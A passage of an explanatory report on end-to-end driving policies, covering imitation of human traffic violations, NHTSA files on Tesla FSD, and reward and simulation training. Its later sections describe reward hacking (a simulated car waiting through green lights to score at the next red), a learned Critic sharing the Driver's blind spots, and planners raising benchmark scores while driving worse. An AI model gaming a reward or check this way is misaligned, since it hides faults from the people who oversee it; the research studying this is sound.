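Goal misgeneralization also requires that the car keep its skills, and a car that drifts out of its lane and cannot steer back has lost one. A car stuck at a green light is harder to classify, because it may still be able to steer and avoid obstacles. A goal of standing still predicts its behaviour badly, since Codevilla's policy with the most data drove until something stopped it and ran 78 per cent of red lights in the new town. "Keep doing what you were doing" describes the behaviour better, but that is a habit that isn't directed at any particular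 outcome.

The failure that Bansal and colleagues warned about comes closer to a misaligned goal. A policy that stopped at stop signs only when it was already slowing down could still drive skillfully, holding its lane and keeping its distance from other vehicles, while driving smoothly through every stop sign. Engineers would still have to show that it was acting as though it had another aim, such as avoiding delay, rather than simply failing to respond to the sign.

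Most of the measured cases are therefore ordinary generalization errors caused by relying on the wrong cue. They would be goal misgeneralization if the cue led the policy to competently pursue the wrong outcome in many different situations, which none of these experiments demonstrated in a car. The difference affects how easily tests can catch the problem. A copycat policy fails as soon as it has to drive, because the car doesn't move, but a policy that follows the traffic could pass closed-loop tests in a busy city for months and fail only when it reached a red light alone.

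## Do end-to-end cars copy the ways people break traffic law?

A policy can break traffic law by accurately copying the people in its recordings, because people in ordinary recordings speed, roll through stop signs and drive straight on from turn-only lanes. This differs from relying on a misleading cue, where the policy has failed to learn what its recordings show. More training on such recordings would make the policy copy them more exactly without making it obey the law more often. The public evidence about cars on the road consists mainly of complaints, a few road tests and regulators' files, most of it about Tesla. It makes copying a plausible cause of some speeding and incomplete stops, but it does not show that copying caused any particular crash.

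### The case for learning values from drivers

In an October 2025 post on X, quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy made the most direct case for copying people. He wrote that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", small versions of the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit. He argued that by training on human data, "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans ...".

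His talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, uses the example of a car approaching an obstacle. The car can keep its speed and brake late, or brake early and gently. Braking earlier is more comfortable but slower, and the right balance depends on the car's speed. Elluswamy also showed a car waiting for the last of several chickens to cross the road, although he saw no risk of a collision. Another car reversed and went around some geese that were standing still. A planner that penalized only delay and collisions would not have favored waiting for the last chicken.

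The argument works best for behaviour like this, where the law gives no answer but most people would recognize a good one. Drivers make many such trade-offs on every trip and couldn't state the rules they follow. Recordings of their driving include trade-offs that the author of a formula might miss. A car that drives like a person is also easier for other people to predict. And hand-written objectives didn't guarantee lawful driving, as Tesla's coded rolling stop showed.

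The argument is weakest where it infers what people value from what they do. A driver who does 40 in a 30 zone may want everyone else to keep to 30 outside her children's school, but a recording of her driving shows only her own speeding. Recordings also don't separate decisions from lapses, since a tired driver who missed a stop sign and an alert driver who judged the junction to be empty may leave almost identical clips. What people do probably matches what they value in the chicken example, but often doesn't with speed limits.

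### What drivers do and what the law requires

In recent British government counts, around half of the cars on 30 mph roads exceeded the limit. The counters are in places where traffic flows freely, so the figure doesn't describe whole trips. Drivers appear to stop fully at stop signs much less often than they keep to the speed limit. During his live-streamed test drive in August 2023, Musk said that hardly any drivers stop fully at stop signs, and that Tesla had to look for examples of the few who do. Tesla had already removed its hand-coded rolling stop, so the new network had to stop fully even though most of the drivers it could learn from did not.

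Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, rather than average ones. A vehicle must also be able to travel legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. If half the drivers on a clear 30 mph road speed, a system that copied them perfectly would speed there half the time. It would fall short of the Act's standard despite having the lowest possible training loss.

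The standard still relies on human judgement. A careful driver may cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry, and a car that never crossed one could block the road for hours. Parliament has in effect asked developers to match a selected group of drivers, and developers who train by imitation have to make a similar selection.

### Choosing whom to copy

Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati, and Elluswamy says that is more than the company could ever store. In his talk, he described several ways to find the useful parts. Cars can save a clip when a preset trigger fires or when a small network recognizes a particular kind of scene. Tesla can also keep cases where its model's prediction differed from what happened.

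These methods select unusual situations, whether or not the driving is good. A driver who does something the model did not predict may be avoiding a crash or causing one. Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a further step, in which reviewers in Buffalo, New York, graded clips. Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do, and Shroff said Tesla used only data from people who handled a situation well.

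Grading strengthens Elluswamy's argument, because Tesla no longer has to assume that average driving is good driving. But the values then come partly from the graders and their instructions. Those instructions are a specification, much like the ones given to the people who rated InstructGPT's answers, and they can be faulty. Uber passengers tend to give high ratings for a smooth, prompt ride, and may not reward a driver for keeping to the limit in a 20 zone.

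A developer can put such judgements into the behavioural cloning loss by giving each recorded moment a weight w:

    minimise over θ:   E [ w(s, a) · ℓ( π_θ(s), a ) ]

    w = 1    copy this moment as usual
    w = 0    ignore it (filtering)
    w > 1    count it more heavily (weighting)

A developer who picks good drivers for a car to copy gives the same weight to everything those drivers do. A driver who brakes smoothly and never crashes may also speed, and training the car on all of her driving would include the speeding.

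Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100,000 clips of cars at stop signs and only 1,000 show a complete stop. If training uses the logarithmic loss, the best-fitting policy stops completely 1 time in 100. Giving each complete stop 99 times the weight of any other clip raises this to half the time, and a weight of 1,881 raises it to 95 per cent. Training on only the 1,000 complete stops would teach the policy to stop every time, but with a hundredth of the data.

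A policy can still learn the wrong rule from the filtered clips. Many drivers who stop completely do so because someone is crossing in front of them. If that is true of 900 of the 1,000 clips, a policy that stops only for crossing traffic would fit 90 per cent of the filtered data. The system would have to learn from the other 100 clips to stop at the sign even when the junction is empty. The company could give each of those 100 clips nine times the weight so that the two groups count equally, but only if it had noticed why the other drivers stopped. A developer can therefore correct a misspecified training signal by filtering and still end up with a misgeneralized goal.

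Selecting training clips also can't add behaviour that no driver shows. If every driver exceeds the speed limit of 20 on a wide, empty street, there are no clips of lawful driving there to choose.

### Four explanations for one violation

When an end-to-end car breaks a traffic law, there are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | In a 30 km/h zone | At a red light | Evidence that would support it |
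|---|---|---|---|
| The car did not perceive the signal | It registers the wrong limit | It registers green, or no light | A log of what the system had detected |
| It copied human habit | It drives about as fast as local drivers do | It enters late or creeps forward, as people do | Violations that are common where human violations are common |
| The company or driver chose the behaviour | It exceeds the limit by the margin someone set | It enters because a setting or rule allows it | The setting, and a change in behaviour when someone alters it |
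| It pursued a misgeneralized goal | It keeps pace with other cars, although its training clips showed lawful speeds | It moves when the cars beside it move | Skilled violations that fit another rule, and knowledge of the training clips |

Copying and goal misgeneralization are the hardest to tell apart because the car may behave the same way in both cases and only the training clips differ. A policy that speeds has copied the selected drivers if they sped, but has learned something else if they all kept to the limit.

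Researchers also need to know which software was driving. Many Teslas have Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, alongside or instead of FSD, and public crash records often don't distinguish them. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, describes a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a 2019 Model 3 failed to stop and killed another driver. Tesla confirmed to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that driver assistance was engaged, but Lambert could say only that it was FSD or Autopilot. It is also unclear which system was engaged in the three fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified from redacted filings. Researchers can't use these crashes as evidence of what Tesla's end-to-end policy learned because they don't know whether it was driving, though the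 crashes still matter for Tesla's safety record.

### Speeding in Europe

The clearest case of chosen behaviour comes from Europe, where the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for supervised use in April 2026. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that one setting let the car exceed the speed limit it recognized by up to 50 per cent, so it could drive at 150 km/h where the limit was 100. RDW said the margin was for safety and traffic flow.

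Sweden's transport administration disagreed and, in a letter of 30 April, recommended voting against EU-wide approval until Tesla switched off the function that allows speeding (trend.at, *Schweden zweifelt an Teslas Fahrerassistenzsystem FSD*, 2026). On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved a lower maximum of 10 per cent. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla itself had requested the change. According to UA.News, the margin also returns to zero each time the car starts.

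An end-to-end car can therefore still follow a number that engineers chose, whether it is a hard limit on the network's output or an input that the network learned to use. Tesla's American software has had a similar control since late 2025, which lets drivers choose among speed profiles from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". If a driver picks a fast profile and the car drives fast, that is not evidence that the network learned the wrong behavior.

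A test in Brussels is harder to interpret. In July 2026, Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 kilometres with FSD. The car exceeded the limit on 55 per cent of the stretches tested in 30 km/h zones and averaged 44 km/h when it did, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. A car has more than twice as much kinetic energy at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

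Three of the four explanations would fit the average of 44 km/h. It is just under 45 km/h, the most that the old margin allowed in a 30 zone. It may also be close to what people drive on those streets. The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) adds that the screen often displayed a limit of 50 even though the car had recognized the sign for 30. If the driving software used the displayed limit, 44 km/h was below the limit it was using, and the error would have occurred in a later part of the system that replaced the correct limit with the wrong one.

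The Brussels Times reports that the car's average speed was even higher when traffic was flowing freely. If that average was above 45, the margin cannot fully explain it, unless the car applied the margin to the wrong limit. The higher speed also counts somewhat against the idea that the car was simply following the vehicles around it, but is consistent with a network that has learned how fast people drive when nothing is in their way.

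Tesla defends its cars' speeds partly by comparing them with those of human drivers. In a study released in September 2026, it said that Teslas using FSD do not speed excessively and that they match the surrounding traffic, according to The Straits Times. Matching traffic can be safer than driving much more slowly, but it also means that the car will speed wherever most people do. If Tesla intends the car to match traffic, the speeding does not come from a misgeneralized goal. The disagreement is then about whether the intended goal is acceptable, as it was with the rolling stop.

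Johanna.be also reported that the car repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it. Yet the group found that the car drove cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. The courtesy supports Elluswamy's argument, and a good copy of ordinary drivers would behave in roughly this way. But so would a network that had learned courteous driving in other countries and had never learned what a cycle-street sign means.

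For now, the driver is legally responsible for correcting such errors. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry told Reuters that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". The testers pointed out that a wrong limit on the screen makes them harder to correct, and compared it to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50.

After RDW's change, someone could test what caused the speeding by driving the same route again with the margin at zero. If the speeding disappeared, the setting would have been the main cause. If it continued only where the screen showed the wrong limit, the fault would be in how the car works out the limit. If it continued even where the screen showed the correct limit, that would be much better evidence of a learned habit.

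### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA's investigation PE25012 is the most directly relevant to lawbreaking by FSD. The agency opened it on 7 October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths, for a fleet of about 2.9 million vehicles. These reports can't be used to estimate how often FSD breaks the law, because some drivers never complain and some complaints may be wrong.

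In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. At least some of these cars appear to have stopped completely before driving on. Human habit is a poor explanation for this, because people often run a light that has just changed, but few stop, wait and then drive straight across on red.

The car might have misread the light, or read one meant for another lane. It might also have overgeneralized a lawful habit. In most of the United States, drivers may turn right on red after stopping if the way is clear, so recordings there contain many clips of cars that stop at a red light, wait for a gap and go. A policy that learned "stop, then go when it's clear" would match those clips but would also drive straight through a red light. This would be a good candidate for goal misgeneralization if the recordings also showed drivers waiting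 for green before going straight. NHTSA has published nothing that tests this explanation, and a misread light remains the simpler one.

Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA took this as a sign that the problem might be repeatable, and says Tesla has since acted to address it there. A fault that recurs at one place suggests a lamp that is hard to see, a map error or confusing signals for neighbouring lanes. But a policy that moves off with the cars beside it could also fail repeatedly where the next lane gets a green arrow first. It would help to know what Tesla changed, because a map correction would point to a perception problem, while new training clips from that junction would fit several explanations.

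Another 18 complaints and one media report describe cars that did not stay stopped at a red light, did not stop fully, or failed to detect or display the light correctly. NHTSA counts these problems together, although an incomplete stop could be a habit copied from human drivers, while a wrongly detected light is a capability failure.

The reports about lanes are also mixed. In some, cars crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or went straight from a turn-only lane. People do both, so copying is plausible. Elluswamy's car crossed a line to get around a puddle, and the same tendency could also lead to these violations. In other reports, cars tried to turn the wrong way onto a road, past wrong-way signs. Very few people do that on purpose, so a missed sign or a bad map is a more likely cause than copying.

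NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the evidence needed to separate these explanations. By December 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline was to include how the system had classified the signals and signs, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do next and what it showed the driver.

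As in the empty-junction example, if the system had logged the light as red, a perception failure would be much less likely. The log would not be conclusive, because Elluswamy calls such outputs auxiliary and says that only the control actions matter in the car.

NHTSA also asked for the FSD version in each case. The investigation covers every version, including those with hand-written planners, so some of the reports may not involve end-to-end driving. In the letter's eleven requests, NHTSA did not ask which human drivers Tesla selected for training, so even complete answers might not settle the questions of copying and goal misgeneralization. NHTSA is instead trying to find out whether drivers have enough warning and time to intervene when FSD makes unexpected manoeuvres.

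Tesla needed more time to answer. In January 2026, it told NHTSA that keyword searches had returned many unrelated records and that it still had 8,313 to review by hand, at about 300 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) also records Tesla's estimate that it could prepare detailed answers for about ten incidents a week. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and any changes to FSD. The opening summary, the information request and the extension memos do not give a cause for any of the incidents.

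### Glare, fog and dust

The best public evidence for telling the explanations apart comes from EA26002, an investigation into crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA upgraded it from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, the next stage, on 18 March 2026. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes capability failures. FSD has a system that should notice when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

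A company's decision to use only cameras can also make a capability failure more likely without giving the car a different goal. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced the warning system as part of the change. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to that system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking which cars had received another update, meant to reduce glare, and it also requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

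Copying could play a smaller part. Suppose low sun turns the camera image almost white, but the human driver lowers the visor, sees the road well enough and keeps her speed. The recording pairs a white image with steady driving. A policy that learns from many such clips may keep its speed when it can't see, although the drivers kept theirs because they could see the road. This possibility follows from how imitation works, but NHTSA has not reported any evidence for it.

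The case also provides little evidence about end-to-end driving in particular. NHTSA dates the fatal crash to 28 November 2023, before Tesla's customers had version 12. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data kept it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

### Robotaxis near schools

The third file concerns cars with no human driver to choose a speed. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened file DP26010 on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles and lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes.

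DP26010 is still a petition review, in which NHTSA must decide whether a full defect investigation is justified, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The agency has 120 days from receiving the petition, which puts the deadline around 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

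If the allegation is true, all four explanations remain possible, although any deliberate choice would be Tesla's rather than a driver's. The car may not have recognized that the school zone was active, since the lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights flash. It may have copied people who ignore such limits. Tesla may allow a margin over the limit, or the policy may keep pace with traffic regardless of the posted limit. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* shows that a hybrid stack can have similar problems.

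A planned test could separate these possibilities, which three short videos can't do. Engineers could send the same car along the same street with the school zone active and inactive, and with and without other traffic. A car that never slowed would probably have missed the change or have no effective rule for it. A car that slowed only when the vehicles around it slowed would be following traffic. If the car always exceeded the limit by the same percentage, the engineers should check for a setting that causes this. They would still need to see Tesla's training clips to find out whether a car that followed traffic had copied that behaviour or misgeneralized from lawful examples.

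## Do rewards and simulation correct what imitation gets wrong?

A policy that only repeats the driver's last action never moves off from a red light. Behavioural cloning does not reveal this failure, but reinforcement learning in a simulator does. When the light turns green and the car stays still, the policy earns no reward for the rest of the trip, and training then makes the actions that led to this outcome less likely.

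Developers add reinforcement learning for two reasons. First, the policy experiences the results of its own mistakes, so it can learn how to recover from situations that careful drivers rarely get into. Bansal and colleagues found that even 30 million examples were not enough for plain behavior cloning, and had to create examples of such recoveries artificially. Second, a reward can penalize events that are rare in the recordings, such as collisions.

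### Imitation with a penalty for crashing

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested the combination at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their planner received the positions of other vehicles, the map, the traffic lights and the route, so it did not have to drive from camera images. It trained on a mixture of two objectives:

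    maximise over π:   E [ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) ]   +   λ · E [ log π(a | s) ]
                       reward while driving            match to the recordings
                       in the simulator

    R = min( d_car − 1, 0 )  +  clip( −1 − d_edge, between −2 and 0 )

λ sets the weight of imitation, and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the reward, d_car is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and d_edge is the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. A car at least a metre from both gets 0, the highest possible reward. At 40 centimetres from a parked van, it gets −0.6. The reward has no term for progress, comfort or traffic law, which the researchers left to imitation.

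To find hard cases, they trained a model to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if an existing Waymo planner drove them. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest tenth of segments. A failure means the car hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
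|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation practised in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The second method lets the policy drive in the simulator and trains it to resemble human driving there, without a reward. On the hardest segments, this produced about half of the improvement over cloning, and adding the reward produced the rest. On ordinary segments, the reward made no measurable difference, since the gap between 2.45 and 2.81 per cent is within the variation between training runs.

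The combined policy also travelled 12 per cent less distance than the human drivers. Its reward did not include progress, so some of its safety may have come from making less progress. In a smaller experiment, adding a modest reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large loss of safety.

Lu and colleagues also sorted a sample of failures by type. In 15 of the 40 from the combined policy, another vehicle ran into the car after the car had departed from the recorded drive. The other vehicles in this simulator replayed their recordings and could not brake, so a real driver might have avoided some of these collisions. Another seven failures happened because the car had strayed into another lane or merged badly. The policy that practised imitation without a reward had no failures of that type, and the reward had no term for lanes.

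### Practice in reconstructed streets

An end-to-end policy needs a simulator that produces camera images. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a real scene from a great many small coloured blobs and can show it from new positions. They reconstructed 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic from 2,000 hours of expert driving and kept 337 of them for testing.

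The policy first learned by imitating the recordings, then alternated between imitation and learning from rewards. It received a penalty, and the run ended, if it hit a moving object, hit a fixed one, strayed too far from the human driver's path, or pointed too far from the human's direction. The last two of these four penalties still trained the policy to resemble the human.

The finished policy had a collision ratio of 0.089, compared with 0.270 for the best of three rival imitation systems. The fairer comparison is with the same network after imitation alone, which had a ratio of 0.229. In the 337 test scenes, that would be roughly 77 collisions after imitation alone and 30 for the finished policy. Training with reward but no further imitation gave a ratio of 0.143 and took the car further from the human's path. The best mixture used four steps of reward for each step of imitation, and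 using eight made both collisions and jerkiness worse.

Gao and colleagues present this as a remedy for causal confusion. The collision figures partly support this claim, because a policy that merely extended its past motion would have hit more of the vehicles that pulled out in front of it. But the figures don't show which cues the policy uses in scenes where nothing goes wrong.

### Waiting for the next red light

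Rewards can also teach a car to wait at green lights. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained Roach, a well-known reinforcement learning planner for the CARLA simulator, and found that it sometimes learned to do this. Roach's reward gives points for driving at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green for a short time, so a car that waits through the green soon collects easy points again for standing still at the next red.

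This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward by exploiting its flaws. More training on Roach's reward did not reliably eliminate it. The behaviour eventually disappeared in many training runs, but the finished policy still slowed down when approaching green lights, presumably to catch the next red.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's reward with one based on finishing the route:

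    r_t = RC_t · (p₁ · p₂ · …)  −  T

RC_t is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the gain while the car is, for example, speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the trip and subtracts a further T = 1 from the reward. A route is worth at most 100 points, so waiting cannot increase the total.

A faulty reward can also leave training stuck. When the researchers quadrupled the experience used for each update, Roach's reward produced a policy that did not drive at all on many routes, because standing still kept its reward for position and direction high. The policy's driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. With the route-based reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

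With 30 times as much experience, the new policy, also called CaRL, reached 64. An imitation planner scored 62, and a rule-based planner with inside knowledge of the test scenarios scored 73. On the nuPlan benchmark, CaRL scored 91.3 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. The best purely imitative planner in the comparison dropped from 89.6 to 82.7. This is good evidence that a planner that learns by driving depends less on traffic behaving exactly as it did in the recordings. However, all these planners had perfect information about their surroundings, and CaRL has driven only in simulation.

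The simple reward is still a proxy. A trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a car that never sets off earns none, so the reward fails Knox and colleagues' check, which compares crashing with staying parked. Its designers kept the crash penalty T small so that the car would not learn to stay still. If a policy can finish the route, the reward still strongly favors avoiding the crash, which would forfeit the other 50 points. The reward gives much weaker guidance on a route that the policy cannot yet finish safely.

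Wayve's Alex Kendall worked on an early version of this approach. Jaeger and colleagues cite his paper *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2019) as an example of work with simple rewards, such as rewarding the car for going forward as fast as possible until an infraction ends the trip. They say such rewards had previously succeeded only where there was no other traffic.

### Driver, Simulator and Critic at Waymo

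In its December 2025 account of its jointly trained design, Waymo describes a loop of three learned systems. The Driver drives, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic judges the driving. Engineers adapt one large foundation model to each task, then train a smaller model to reproduce each adapted one, because the large models are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

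In the inner loop, the Driver trains in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties based on the Critic's judgement of its actions. The outer loop starts on real roads, where the Critic flags poor driving by Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo generates a better alternative for each case, trains the Driver on it, and tests the result in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem has been fixed. A safety review comes before release. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds the human driving it used to rely on. Its cars' behaviour should therefore depend less on the habits of human drivers than it once did, and more on the Critic's standards.

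Because the three systems come from one model, they may share its mistakes. If the foundation model represented a fallen traffic cone as litter, the Driver would run over the cone, the Simulator would be unlikely to put a closed lane behind it, and the Critic would rate the driving as sensible because it also treated the cone as litter.

In a hypothetical example, the Driver makes 100 mistakes. If the Critic misses a tenth of them at random, it misses 10. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the Critic shares, it misses those 50 and a tenth of the others, or 55 in total. Training on the Critic's judgements would then remove the 45 mistakes it caught, and the Driver would receive perfect marks while still making the 55 that the Critic misses.

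Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* acknowledges the danger that the Driver can end up "grading its own homework" without a "robust and discerning Critic". Waymo tunes the Critic to catch many kinds of fault, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and combines it with calibrated driving data. It also uses feedback from riders and local communities, and human experts take part in release decisions. These sources matter because they don't depend on the foundation model. Waymo's explicit object outputs also help because geometry determines whether two outlines overlap, although the result is only as accurate as the outlines.

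The reply describes what a good Critic has to do, but neither of Waymo's posts reports how often the Critic misses a mistake. Waymo could measure this by having a critic built on an unrelated model grade the same drives, then asking people to judge their disagreements. If Waymo followed its own procedure, the software in the cars that drove into active construction zones had passed all these checks, so the checks can miss a serious fault. These incidents don't show that the shared model was the reason.

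### When the simulated traffic is wrong

Replayed traffic doesn't react to what the car does. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video, and says that traffic must react for a simulator to support reinforcement learning. But when a simulator learns traffic behavior from recordings, the traffic can react badly.

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) examined TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic simulator. In one scene, the simulator controlled every vehicle and sent the test car and the car behind it through a junction without slowing. When the researchers instead made the test car stop as the light turned yellow, as it had in the recording, the car behind failed to react and drove into it. Training a policy to avoid collisions in such a scene would penalize it for stopping at junctions.

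The likely cause is that a model which controls all the traffic can coordinate its movements, so the following car never has to cope with a leader that brakes unexpectedly. In 24.8 per cent of 4,393 scenes, putting the test car back on its recorded path lowered the simulator's realism score by more than 0.05, which was the gap between TrafficBots and the leading simulator on a public ranking. The figure measures the realism of the traffic, not how often a policy learned to run lights. Schofield and colleagues propose training the simulator with randomly chosen vehicles following their recordings, so that it learns to react to vehicles it does not control.

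Simulated images can also mislead a policy. The reconstructed streets in *RAD* tend to produce noisy images after a collision or a large departure from the recorded path, which is one reason those events end the run. If smaller departures also blurred the image slightly, a policy could learn to steer towards wherever the image was sharpest. That would keep it near the human's path in the simulator, but on a real street the image wouldn't get blurrier as the car left that path.

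### Scoring four seconds of driving

Researchers now train many planners on the score that other researchers will use to evaluate them. A popular score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real drives. *FlowR2A* (2026), for example, constructs its training reward from this score. In NAVSIM, a planner sees a scene once and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A standard controller then steers a simulated car along that path. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the other vehicles follow their recordings throughout and that the planner cannot revise its path.

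The first version of the score is:

    score = NC · DAC · ( 5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C ) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP is the car's progress compared with that of a rule-based planner, the same kind that won the nuPlan tests. TTC is 1 if the time to collision with another vehicle never gets too short, and C is 1 if the ride stays within comfort limits.

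Suppose that the rule-based planner covers 20 metres in the four seconds. A learned planner stays behind a slow cyclist and covers 16 metres, safely and smoothly. Its progress is 16/20 = 0.8, and its score is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. If it instead moves into the oncoming lane, passes the cyclist and stays in that lane, it covers 20 metres with nobody close ahead. The oncoming lane is part of the drivable area, so the car gets full marks for everything, and driving on the wrong side raises its score to 1.0.

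NAVSIM's second version closes this gap. As *SparseDriveV2* (2026) sets out, it multiplies the score by two further factors, for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average:

    score = NC · DAC · DDC · TL · ( 5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·C + 2·EC ) / 16

According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the direction factor is 1 for less than two metres of wrong-way travel, 0.5 between two and six metres, and 0 beyond that, so the car in the oncoming lane would score zero.

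The correction introduces another dependence on human driving. *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) explains that the second version waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording failed the same check. This avoids penalizing a planner for crossing the line to pass a broken-down lorry, or for an error in the map. It also lets the planner run a red light without penalty if the recorded driver ran it.

### Higher scores, rougher plans

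Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested whether planners whose scores improve also drive better. They first confirmed the gap in the original formula with 42 pairs of paths that differed only in the side of the road. The wrong-way paths ran 8.8 metres against traffic on average, but the mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

They then compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning. Higher is better in every column of the table except the last, which measures how much the planned path zigzags.

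| Planner | Score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Zigzag, in radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

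The first three raised their scores while their lane keeping got worse and their plans became less steady, though Qwen-Drive's small drop on driving direction could be due to chance. NoRD improved on every measure shown. It started from a much lower score, so it had more to gain from simply driving better, and it can choose only from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving.

The zigzags barely lower a planner's score because the controller smooths the path before the benchmark scores it. In one scene, a visibly wavering plan from the newer DiffusionDrive scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's paths and removed 70 to 74 per cent of the zigzag, the planner's average score changed by less than 0.01. The comfort limits hardly distinguish between planners either, since only 0.14 per cent of all the drives failed them.

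ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive also left the road less often and made better progress. These are real improvements, so the planners had not learned only to cheat. But the improvements could depend on the controller. The researchers let planners drive for four seconds in simulated scenes, with a new plan every half second. In one condition the usual controller followed each plan, and in the other the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

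| Planner | With the controller, before and after reward | Moved exactly as planned, before and after reward |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

With the controller, reward training cut the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27, out of 288. Without the controller, reward training raised the number from 26 to 111. In an earlier run without the controller, 82.6 per cent of Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slowing down soon. But each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment, so the car never slowed down as planned. The planned speed for a given moment rose at every update in 196 of 287 scenes, compared with only one scene before reward training.

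Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may have concealed flaws in the plans that appear once it is removed, although they have not isolated the cause. A real car's controller and brakes also respond differently from the simulated ones. A company that trained on this score would have to repeat the tests with the car's actual controls before trusting the gain.

### Replacing the formula

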